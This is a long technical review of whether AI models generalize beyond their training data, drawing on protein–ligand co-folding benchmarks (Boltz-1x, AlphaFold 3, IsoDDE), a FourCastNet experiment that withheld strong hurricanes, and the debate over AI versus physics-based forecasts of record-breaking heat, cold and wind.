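Other comparisons favor AI. *PoseX* (2025) reports that AI methods consistently beat physics-based ones in overall success at cross-docking, which means docking a ligand into a protein structure that was determined experimentally with a different ligand. *Cross-docking and redocking reveal distinct determinants of success* also puts AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and DiffDock near the top at cross-docking, but warns about overlap with training data. For one protein in that comparison, AlphaFold 3 had trained on 56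 of the 69 test complexes.

A chemist without a suitable laboratory structure therefore has good reason to try co-folding first. But co-folding is still brittle, because its success depends heavily on whether the training data included similar complexes.

### Receptors from unfamiliar families

G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs) are proteins in the cell membrane that pass signals into the cell, and many drugs target them. For *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) collected 253 human GPCR complexes from 74 families that had no structures in Boltz-1's training data. They used these to test Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that discourages physically impossible poses.

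Boltz-1x predicted the part of the receptor inside the membrane well, with an average error of 1.44 ångströms. It did much worse on ligands, where only 37% of its top-ranked poses were correct, even with errors of up to 2.5 ångströms allowed.

In 55 of the 253 complexes, Boltz-1x put the ligand in the wrong place altogether. Some drugs bind to a GPCR outside its main pocket, but Boltz-1x often put these in the main pocket anyway. Walters found the same problem when he ran Boltz-1 on 16 proteins, repeating part of a study by researchers at AstraZeneca. For most of the ligands that bind outside the main pocket, the error was more than 10 ångströms. All of those structures were old enough to be in the training data, so the model probably failed because far more of the examples showed ligands in the main pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues' finding that models usually locate the right pocket is therefore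 a poor guide for these drugs.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and similarity to the training data, which seems to contradict Runs N' Poses. But they measured receptor sequence similarity and ligand chemical similarity separately, and Škrinjar and colleagues had found that such measures miss many complexes with nearly identical poses. The receptors also all came from new families, so they may have varied too little in familiarity to show a trend.

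The two studies do agree about Boltz-2. It improved on Boltz-1x mainly for the 73 GPCR complexes that its newer training data covered. For the other 180, the difference was not statistically significant.

Physics-based docking corrected many of Boltz-1x's mistakes. The team took 84 complexes in which the ligand was in roughly the right place but in the wrong pose, and docked the ligand again into the predicted receptor. For 45 of the 84, the top five docked poses included a correct one. So the predicted receptor often contained enough information to find the right pose, even though Boltz-1x had missed it.

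Most of the team works for Schrödinger, which sells the docking software. The count also favors docking somewhat, because it covers only Boltz-1x's failures and omits any correct poses that docking would have spoiled. A user would also need to know that the predicted pocket was correct.

Wrong poses can make later simulations of drug binding fail. The team ran simulations that estimate how strongly related drugs bind, using 14 sets of drugs for which the method works when it starts from a laboratory structure. When it started from Boltz-1x's predictions, it failed on seven of the sets. In one of the other seven sets, the simulation worked even though the ligand was upside down, because the drugs differed only near the middle of a roughly symmetrical molecule.

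### IsoDDE

The best evidence that a model can do much better on unfamiliar complexes comes from Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. Its IsoDDE system succeeded on 50% of the least similar complexes in Runs N' Poses, more than double AlphaFold 3's 23.3%. The public version of the benchmark has only 76 complexes in this group, according to Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*. A 50% success rate on 76 complexes has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. IsoDDE's lead was smaller on FoldBench, a more general benchmark, at 76.0% to 64.9%.

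One of the complexes IsoDDE predicted correctly has an inhibitor bound in a pocket that is hidden until the inhibitor opens it. AlphaFold 3 got this complex wrong. The result suggests that the sequence and ligand are enough to predict at least some of the complexes AlphaFold 3 gets wrong.

Isomorphic Labs has disclosed IsoDDE's test results but very little about how it works. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* describes a 27-page technical report that contains little detail about the method. The company's president called the models "profoundly different" from other efforts and said the company had no plans to reveal how. Its director of machine learning said its data strategy includes public data, synthetic data and data it tries to license. The company has also built versions for its partners that use different data from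 the version in the report.

IsoDDE's training data matters because Runs N' Poses groups complexes by their similarity to public structures from before October 2021. If IsoDDE also learned from private structures that resemble the test complexes, those complexes were more familiar to it than their groups suggest. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that nobody outside IsoDDE's developer knows how much private data contributed. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team was making gains with public data.

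IsoDDE was still proprietary as of November 2026, so outside researchers can't repeat the binding-site mutation tests on it. It could be much more accurate on unfamiliar complexes and still wrongly place ATP in a binding site whose residues have been mutated to phenylalanine.

Open models have not caught up on unfamiliar ligands. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) introduces OpenDDE, an open model it describes as reaching IsoDDE's level, but the supporting results are mainly for antibodies. When Jang and colleagues ran OpenDDE on FoldBench's protein–ligand complexes, it got 55.3% right, compared with 61.2% for AlphaFold 3. They also combined the internal tables of AlphaFold 3 and three newer models, which improved results on most benchmarks. But on the low-similarity subset of Runs N' Poses, their best combination succeeded on 28.9% of ligands,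 the same as AlphaFold 3 alone.

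## Weather models and hurricanes stronger than their training data

One of the most direct ways to test whether a model can go beyond its training examples is to retrain it without some of them. Bryant and Noé did this for proteins when they built CFold. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the hurricane experiment mentioned earlier, in which the model trained without strong storms failed on Category 5 ones. Google DeepMind's cyclone model, however, has forecast real hurricanes about as well as the US National Hurricane Center, and often better. The two results are compatible because the storms DeepMind's model forecast well were rare but had many precedents in its training data.

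Hurricanes and typhoons are the same kind of storm, a tropical cyclone, in different oceans. Forecasters rank them from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at the center, so strength is also measured by pressure, in hectopascals (hPa). "Gray swans" are storms that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain none.

### Learning to step the atmosphere forward

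A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations that govern how air moves, one short step at a time. An AI weather model instead learns to predict each step from past weather data. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF made ERA5 by running a physics-based model and repeatedly adjusting it to fit observations. The reconstruction covers the entire global atmosphere, including places where nobody took measurements.

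FourCastNet, the model that Sun and colleagues retrained, describes the atmosphere with 20 variables at points a quarter of a degree apart. If $x(t)$ is the state of the atmosphere at time $t$, the model predicts

$$x(t+6\text{ hours}) = M(x(t), \theta)$$

where $M$ is a neural network and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input. A five-day forecast therefore takes 20 steps, and an early error affects all the later ones. Once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than leading physics-based ones.

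*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for the starting conditions of each forecast. The equations of motion in physics-based models hold for a storm of any strength, but FourCastNet can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data only if what it learned from weaker storms also applies to it.

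### Taking out the strong storms

Sun and colleagues began with ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and made four reduced versions:

| Training set | What the team removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong storms | Every snapshot of the globe with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data |
| Control | A random quarter of the data, but no snapshots with strong storms |
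| No strong Western Pacific storms | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Snapshots with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

In ERA5, 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 and 970 hPa to Category 5. Real storms of those categories have lower pressures, because ERA5 understates the strength of intense storms. The control set shows whether removing a quarter of the data does harm by itself.

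The team trained five models on each set, starting from different random parameters. They tested all 25 models on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, so the five models trained on each set made 255 forecasts per storm.

One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours in 2023. The models trained on the full and control sets forecast this rapid strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa. In all 255 forecasts from the models trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first, then slowly regained strength, but its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. These forecasts were for a moderate Category 3 storm, but Lee reached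 Category 5.

Nothing in the forecasts signaled the error. Forecasters often treat disagreement between forecasts from slightly different starting conditions as a sign of uncertainty, but all 255 forecasts agreed that Lee would weaken. They agreed partly because the team shrank ECMWF's differences in starting conditions to a tenth of their original size. Still, larger differences would not have added any strong storms to the models' training data.

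The results for all 20 storms were similar. When a forecast began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms had some success until the storm neared that pressure, and then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply. When a forecast began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these models weakened the storm back toward the range in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The control models did about as well as the fully trained ones, so the smaller amount of training data doesn't explain the failure.

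The models trained without strong storms matched the fully trained models on global and tropical weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Tracks are easier to forecast because they depend mostly on large-scale winds, which aren't unusual. A tester who looked only at average errors would have rated all these models about equally.

### Strong storms in other oceans

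The models trained without strong Western Pacific storms did much better on that ocean's Category 5 storms than the models trained without strong storms anywhere. They forecast strengthening for every storm, often to well below 970 hPa, and on 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as the fully trained models. Removing only the North Atlantic's strong storms gave similar results there. This surprised Sun and colleagues because FourCastNet could have used the location information implicit in its inputs to learn separate patterns for each ocean.

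Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were just as low. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water vapor. A model seems to need examples of strong storms driven by the same process, but these can come from another part of the world.

The heavy rain in Dubai in 2024 may be a similar case. It was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet two newer AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that the researchers who studied these forecasts attribute this success to similar events from other regions in the training data, an effect they call "translocation".

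### Winds that don't fit the pressure

In a tropical cyclone, the pressure difference pushes air toward the center. The centrifugal effect of circling the center and the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation push it outward. Above the layer of air nearest the surface, these forces almost cancel, which meteorologists call gradient-wind balance:

$$g\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV$$

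Here $V$ is the speed of the wind around the center, $r$ is the distance from the center, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ depends on latitude. $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure. It is lowest at the center of the storm, and the left side of the equation measures how steeply it rises outward.

At 20 degrees latitude and 50 kilometers from the center of a storm, a wind of 50 meters per second requires $Z$ to rise by about 5.4 meters per kilometer. A wind of 25 meters per second requires a rise of only about 1.4 meters per kilometer. A forecast with the right wind but the wrong slope describes a storm that couldn't persist in that form.

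The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance, as expected of a reconstruction that uses a physics-based model. FourCastNet's storms did not satisfy it within about 200 kilometers of the center, even when the model had trained on all the data. The winds implied by the pressure were about as strong as the forecast winds, but peaked too far from the center.

This suggests that FourCastNet had not learned the relationship, but it doesn't explain the failure on Category 5 storms, because the fully trained models violated the balance about as badly and still forecast those storms fairly well. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main cause was the lack of comparable storms in training, and that forcing a model to satisfy the balance might not fix the failure.

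### DeepMind's cyclone model in two hurricane seasons

DeepMind's model trains on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026). The cyclone records probably help it predict wind speed, since ERA5 underestimates the winds in strong storms. The model's ensemble had 50 forecasts in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its real-time operations in 2025. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the center's official forecasts with those of several models. In the table below, the physics-based model is ECMWF's global model for track and a US regional hurricane model for wind speed.

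| Average error in 2025 | Official forecast | DeepMind | Physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days ahead (nautical miles) | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days ahead | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 |
| Atlantic wind speed, 3 days ahead (knots) | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 |
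| Atlantic wind speed, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.8 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 3 days ahead | 10.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 5 days ahead | 14.2 | 16.7 | 12.0 |

DeepMind's model was clearly better than the official forecast on most tracks, about equal on Atlantic wind speeds, and worse on eastern Pacific ones. The five-day averages cover only 49 to 59 forecasts, many of them for the same storms. Forecasters could consult DeepMind's model, so the official forecasts aren't a purely human baseline.

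Wind speeds were hard to forecast in the Atlantic season. Three of its five hurricanes reached Category 5, and storms strengthened by at least 30 knots within a day on 23 occasions. ECMWF's physics-based global model had an average wind-speed error of 29.6 knots three days ahead, barely better than the 31.0 knots of a simple statistical baseline. Physics-based models can therefore forecast intensity badly too, probably because a global model's grid is too coarse to capture a storm's core.

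Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 with winds of 185 miles per hour. A week earlier, models disagreed about its path, but DeepMind's correctly predicted both the path and the Category 5 strength, Michigan Public (2025) reports. Five days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center predicted that Melissa would strengthen rapidly to Category 4, according to NOAA, its parent agency. ECMWF notes that some forecasts in its own physics-based ensemble also included the rapid strengthening.

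In August 2026, DeepMind and its collaborators published their results in *Nature*. Google DeepMind says that in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through September 6, the model's five-day track errors for 2026 were as much as 30% smaller than the National Hurricane Center's, while its wind-speed errors were about the same. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell shifted more than the official ones, which makes evacuations harder to plan.

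Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures, so these evaluations are not fully independent of DeepMind. But they measure forecast errors against storms' recorded positions and wind speeds, which leaves little room for favoritism.

Other AI models predict intensity much less accurately. Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AI model was worse than simple climatology at predicting storm strength in 2025. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, call underestimating strength a persistent tendency of AI models. In tests on 2025 storms, ECMWF's correction cut the error of its AI model's single forecasts to about a third. So even models trained on strong storms can underestimate their strength.

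### Why the two results don't conflict

Melissa was one of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes ever recorded, but it was not a new kind of event for a model trained on storms worldwide. Sun and colleagues put the global average at five to seven Category 5 storms a year, so DeepMind's cyclone records probably contain well over a hundred. DeepMind's model should therefore be compared with the FourCastNet models trained on all the data, which also forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. To refute the removal experiment, someone would have to train DeepMind's model without strong storms and show that it could still predict them. A storm stronger than any in the model's training data, across all oceans, would also be a good test.

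The experiment doesn't show what newer models can do, though. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little compute to train. It is deterministic, so it gives one forecast for each set of starting conditions. A deterministic model that minimizes average error tends to predict the middle of the plausible outcomes, so its extremes are too weak. A model trained to produce an ensemble can include an extreme outcome without making it the main prediction. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail too because they learn in much the same way, but acknowledge that this is speculation. Their guess is reasonable, because running a network 1,000 times gives more chances of an extreme forecast but adds no information about storms missing from the training data.

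Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three newer ensemble models on 178 cyclones. One was FGN, which has the same basic design as DeepMind's cyclone model. FGN predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025, but it underestimated peak winds.

FGN's storms with lower pressure had stronger winds, much as they should, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's operational data. This is encouraging, but such a correlation is a looser requirement than gradient-wind balance, which applies at each distance from a storm's center. All three models had trained on strong storms, so the study can't show whether they would do well without that training.

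Nobody appears to have repeated the removal experiment on a newer global forecasting model. The closest attempt probably used StormGen, a model that generates possible rainstorms over southeast Texas. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) withheld the 96 rainfall sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. They then used StormGen to generate 32 continuations of each sequence from its first hours. For a typical withheld storm, about 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity.

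That is some evidence that a generative model can go beyond its training examples. But the boundary between training and withheld storms combined duration and intensity, so a withheld storm could resemble one training storm in length and another in intensity. StormGen also tends to make storms too wet. For Harvey, its median rainfall over two Houston watersheds was 268 millimeters in 24 hours, compared with 168 in the reference data. Most importantly, the team set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict one from the starting conditions, which it couldn't do without strong storms in its training data.

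## Weather models and record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The hurricane experiment took strong storms out of a model's training data. A less artificial test is to wait until the weather breaks a record, then check how well existing models forecast it. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) did this for heat, cold and wind, and concluded that AI models have trouble going beyond their training data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026) dispute that conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about how to score a forecast.

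### The physics-based model's lead on records

Zhang and colleagues divided the world's land, apart from Antarctica, into about 244,000 cells, each a quarter of a degree wide. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that most AI models train on. A later value beyond any of these limits counts as a record, so an unusually mild January afternoon can be a heat record.

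They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records at two times of day throughout 2020. One heatwave can produce thousands of heat records because each cell counts separately at each time. Heat records still make up only about 0.09% of all combinations of cell and time, so they barely affect a model's average score.

The team tested three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, along with operational versions of the first two, which start from the data available to forecasters in real time. They compared these with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly beat HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

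The AI models forecast too few records, and they underestimated temperatures during record heat and overestimated them during record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES's errors grew much less, and for cold records they hardly grew at all. Zhang and colleagues think the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, and that a physics-based model has no such cap.

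Scoring a model only on records that occurred can reward it for predicting too many, so they compared errors in cases where HRES and the operational GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one followed. HRES still had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases. They also compared each model's trade-off between missed records and false alarms. When they adjusted both models to catch the same share of records, a higher proportion of HRES's record forecasts came true.

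### Why an ideal forecast underpredicts records

Deterministic AI models usually train to minimize squared error or something close to it. If a model forecasts $a$ and the weather turns out to be $X$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-X)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(X) + (a-\mathbb{E}[X])^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice of $a$ is the average of the possible outcomes. If 30 °C and 40 °C are equally likely, the model should forecast 35 °C, even though that won't happen. HRES instead simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will forecast something close to 30 °C or 40 °C.

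A forecast of the average will look worse on more extreme records even if it is perfect. Suppose a day's temperature differs from normal by $X = S + N$, where $S$ is a signal that forecasters can detect in advance and $N$ is noise that they can't. Let both be normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, and independent of each other. The ideal forecast is then $S$. Now take only the days on which $X$ turned out to equal some value $x$. Since $S$ and $N$ have the same distribution and play the same part in the sum, they must have the same average on those days. Those averages add up to $x$, so

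$$\mathbb{E}[S \mid X = x] = \frac{x}{2}$$

On days that turn out 4 degrees warmer than normal, the ideal forecast averages 2 degrees above normal, and on days 10 degrees warmer, it averages 5. On days $x$ degrees warmer than normal, the average underprediction is therefore $x/2$, which grows without limit as $x$ rises. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that the average underprediction for a given forecast never shrinks as the threshold for choosing cases rises.

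This selection effect seriously weakens the case for a cap, because it would produce the same pattern of growing errors. But it doesn't explain why HRES did better. In the simple model, HRES's forecast would be $S$ plus a new draw of noise. That noise averages zero on record days, so HRES would also fall short by $x/2$ on average, and the extra noise would make its typical error larger.

The timing doesn't fit well either. If the noise has a smaller variance than the signal, the ideal forecast falls short by only a small fraction of $x$, equal to the noise's share of the total variance. If the noise has a tenth of the signal's variance, the shortfall is $x/11$. Forecasts a day or two ahead have the least noise, so selection should matter least for them, but HRES had its largest advantage at that range.

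Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of the heat records they examined. A random member of that ensemble should be warmer than the average about half the time. HRES may therefore forecast higher temperatures in general, or it may capture local detail that the ensemble misses.

### Misses and false alarms

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later compared the deterministic models in more detail. They started HRES and three AI models from the same data and scored all four against the same data for 2022. The table gives results for HRES and two of the AI models, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

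| Type of record | Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |

HRES catches more heat records partly because it forecasts 50% more of them than occur. It ranks first on a score that counts only observed records and so ignores the resulting false alarms. At longer lead times, it ranks last on another common score, which can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Neither weighting suits every user. A city deciding whether to open cooling centers would probably accept several false alarms to avoid one miss.

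Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how much information each forecast contained and how well its values matched what happened. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about coming records, and most of the difference in their scores came from how often and how strongly they forecast extremes. Users can correct for that difference. For example, if temperatures above 38 °C have often followed GraphCast forecasts of 36 °C, a forecaster can issue a 38 °C warning when GraphCast forecasts 36 °C.

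An earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), tested how much such a correction could help. It converted each model's forecasts for 2020 into probabilities based on what had followed similar forecasts. GraphCast then beat HRES on every type of record and at every lead time tested. Because the paper fitted the conversion to the same year it scored, the result shows what the forecasts could achieve with an ideal correction, which a forecaster working in advance wouldn't have.

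### Scoring an ensemble

Both October replies avoid comparing an average with a single simulation by testing AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

The Brier score measures how well a forecast predicts whether an event will happen. If the forecast gives a record a probability of $p$, the score is $(p-1)^2$ when the record occurs and $p^2$ when it doesn't. Lower is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also takes account of how extreme the weather is. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold. The threshold-weighted version counts only thresholds at or above a chosen value $u$, such as the old record:

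$$\text{twCRPS}_u(F,x) = \int_u^\infty \big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most $z$, $x$ is the observed temperature, and $\mathbf{1}\{x\le z\}$ is 1 if $x\le z$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the old record is 40 °C. One ensemble has members at 37, 39, 41 and 43 °C, so it puts the probability of a new record at one half. Another has all its members below 40 °C.

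| Observed temperature | Score | Members at 37, 39, 41 and 43 °C | All members below 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 °C | Brier | 0.25 | 1 |
| 42 °C | twCRPS | 0.875 | 2 |
| 38 °C | Brier | 0.25 | 0 |
| 38 °C | twCRPS | 0.375 | 0 |

If the temperature reaches 42 °C, the twCRPS for the first ensemble adds $0.5^2$ for the degree from 40 to 41, $0.75^2$ for 41 to 42, and $0.25^2$ for 42 to 43. This ensemble scores much better if the record is broken and somewhat worse if it isn't. If 42 °C and 38 °C are the only possible outcomes, its average is better on both scores whenever the chance of 42 °C is above one in four.

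A forecaster gets the best expected result on either score by stating the true probabilities, so exaggerating them can't help on average. The scores in the two replies are also adjusted for ensemble size, so a larger ensemble has no automatic advantage.

### AI ensembles on heat and cold

Wessel and colleagues tested two Google DeepMind ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. WeatherNext 2 is an operational version of FGN, and WeatherGen is an operational version of an earlier model, GenCast. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

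Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted. For WeatherNext 2, the share was 9% to 17%. For example, on July 19, 2022, London was hotter than all 50 members of the physics-based ensemble had predicted 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

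This contrast overstates the advantage of AI. The share of records above every member does not account for false alarms, and weather services rarely use raw ensemble output. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, the share fell to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. However, the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's, so the AI ensembles still led, but by less.

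Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind over land in 2022. These were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time tested. Two days ahead, they improved the twCRPS by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the improvements were smaller, at 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold.

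About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for record heat at two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred and the physics-based ensemble had overestimated the chance of one. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented heat. The other three ensembles also did better on the heat records that occurred, which accounted for 42% to 46% of their improvement.

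Van Velthoven and colleagues then raised the threshold above the old record, in steps based on how much each month's extremes usually vary from year to year. At two standard deviations above the record, the AI ensembles' advantage in forecasting heat two days ahead grew to 55–62%, which seems to be the opposite of what a cap would produce. But only 28 observations were that hot, many probably from the same heatwaves, and the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On those 28 observations, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble by ordinary CRPS.

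For the 203 cold observations at least two standard deviations below the old record, all four AI ensembles made better two-day forecasts than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2's average twCRPS (lower is better) was 0.38, compared with 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble.

### Weaker results for wind

ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 also beat the physics-based ensemble on wind records, with a twCRPS 16% to 19% better two days ahead, while GenCast-mini's was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations above the old record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse than the ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds more than five times as often as they occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the ensemble at every lead time and every threshold up to that level.

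Wind is probably harder to predict because it changes sharply over short distances, while temperature varies more smoothly. When the position of a narrow wind peak is uncertain, forecasting an average flattens the peak, which may explain why GraphCast and Aurora missed about nine in ten wind records. Ensembles don't have to flatten peaks this way. Van Velthoven and colleagues used grid cells spanning 1.5 degrees, or more than 160 kilometers from north to south, so their results are weak evidence about local gusts.

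### Which data count as the truth

The ranking of models also depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Two choices are ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, the real-time estimate of current weather that ECMWF uses to start its forecasts. The operational analysis has finer detail, especially in mountains, but it comes from the same system as HRES. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, but HRES against the operational analysis. They also scored HRES and the operational AI models against the operational analysis, and HRES again did better.

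Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 on their coarser grid. They chose the records using ERA5, then measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against each dataset.

| Typical error on records | HRES | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, measured against ERA5 (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 to 1.48 |
| Heat, measured against the operational analysis (°C) | 0.87 | 1.40 to 1.49 |
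| Wind, measured against ERA5 (meters per second) | 1.35 | 1.50 to 1.60 |
| Wind, measured against the operational analysis (meters per second) | 1.16 | 1.43 to 1.53 |

For both heat and cold, which model does better depends on the dataset. The ranking for heat also reverses in cases where both HRES and an AI model had forecast a record, which is how Zhang and colleagues checked for selection effects. But the AI models in this test were trained on ERA5, so measuring them against the operational analysis puts them at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues ran their check with a version of GraphCast also trained on the operational analysis, and HRES still did better. The reversal therefore weakens their result for temperature but doesn't refute it. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever dataset the team used.

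The same problem affects the replies. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in 2022 using ERA5 and 795,818 using the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Their main results use the operational analysis, which WeatherNext 2 was also trained on. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI ensembles for records three days ahead, but the AI ensembles did better three and a half days ahead, when it is daytime over most of the world's land.

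Thermometer readings are a more independent check. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. Between 50% and 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles' lead is therefore probably real, but smaller than the main results suggest. The evidence for it comes from a single year of forecasts, and Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature.

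### Whether the records were new to the models

Weather that broke the records of 1979 to 2017 may still be in a model's training data. The version of GraphCast that made the 2020 forecasts was trained on data through 2019. The operational version that Zhang and colleagues used was trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the weather they tested it on. It still did worse than HRES on records, so a lack of similar examples can't be the whole explanation. A tendency to forecast averages would cause this error even on familiar weather.

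Wessel and colleagues used the same 1979–2017 baseline for their 2022 test, although WeatherNext 2 had trained on data through 2021. In a stable climate, a given month in 2022 has a 1 in 40 chance of beating the 39 years from 1979 to 2017, and a 1 in 44 chance of beating all 43 years through 2021. So about one in eleven months that beat the 1979–2017 baseline would not beat the longer one. The share is probably higher in a warming climate, because recent years are more likely to have set records.

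Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring records against the years 1979 to 2021, which include the training years of all four AI ensembles. GenCast-mini, trained only on data through 2018, still beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, so later training data don't explain the replies' main result.

A more basic objection to all these tests is that a local record may still be within the range of a global model's training data. The United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time in July 2022, but that temperature is common in southern Spain in summer. A global model uses the same network everywhere, so it may be able to apply what it learned from Spanish heat to London, much as FourCastNet applied what it learned from strong storms in other oceans.

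Zhang and colleagues call their records out of distribution because at least one value lies beyond its local range in the training period. This rule is clear and practical, but it is a poor guide to whether the model has seen similar weather elsewhere, which the storm-removal experiment tests better.

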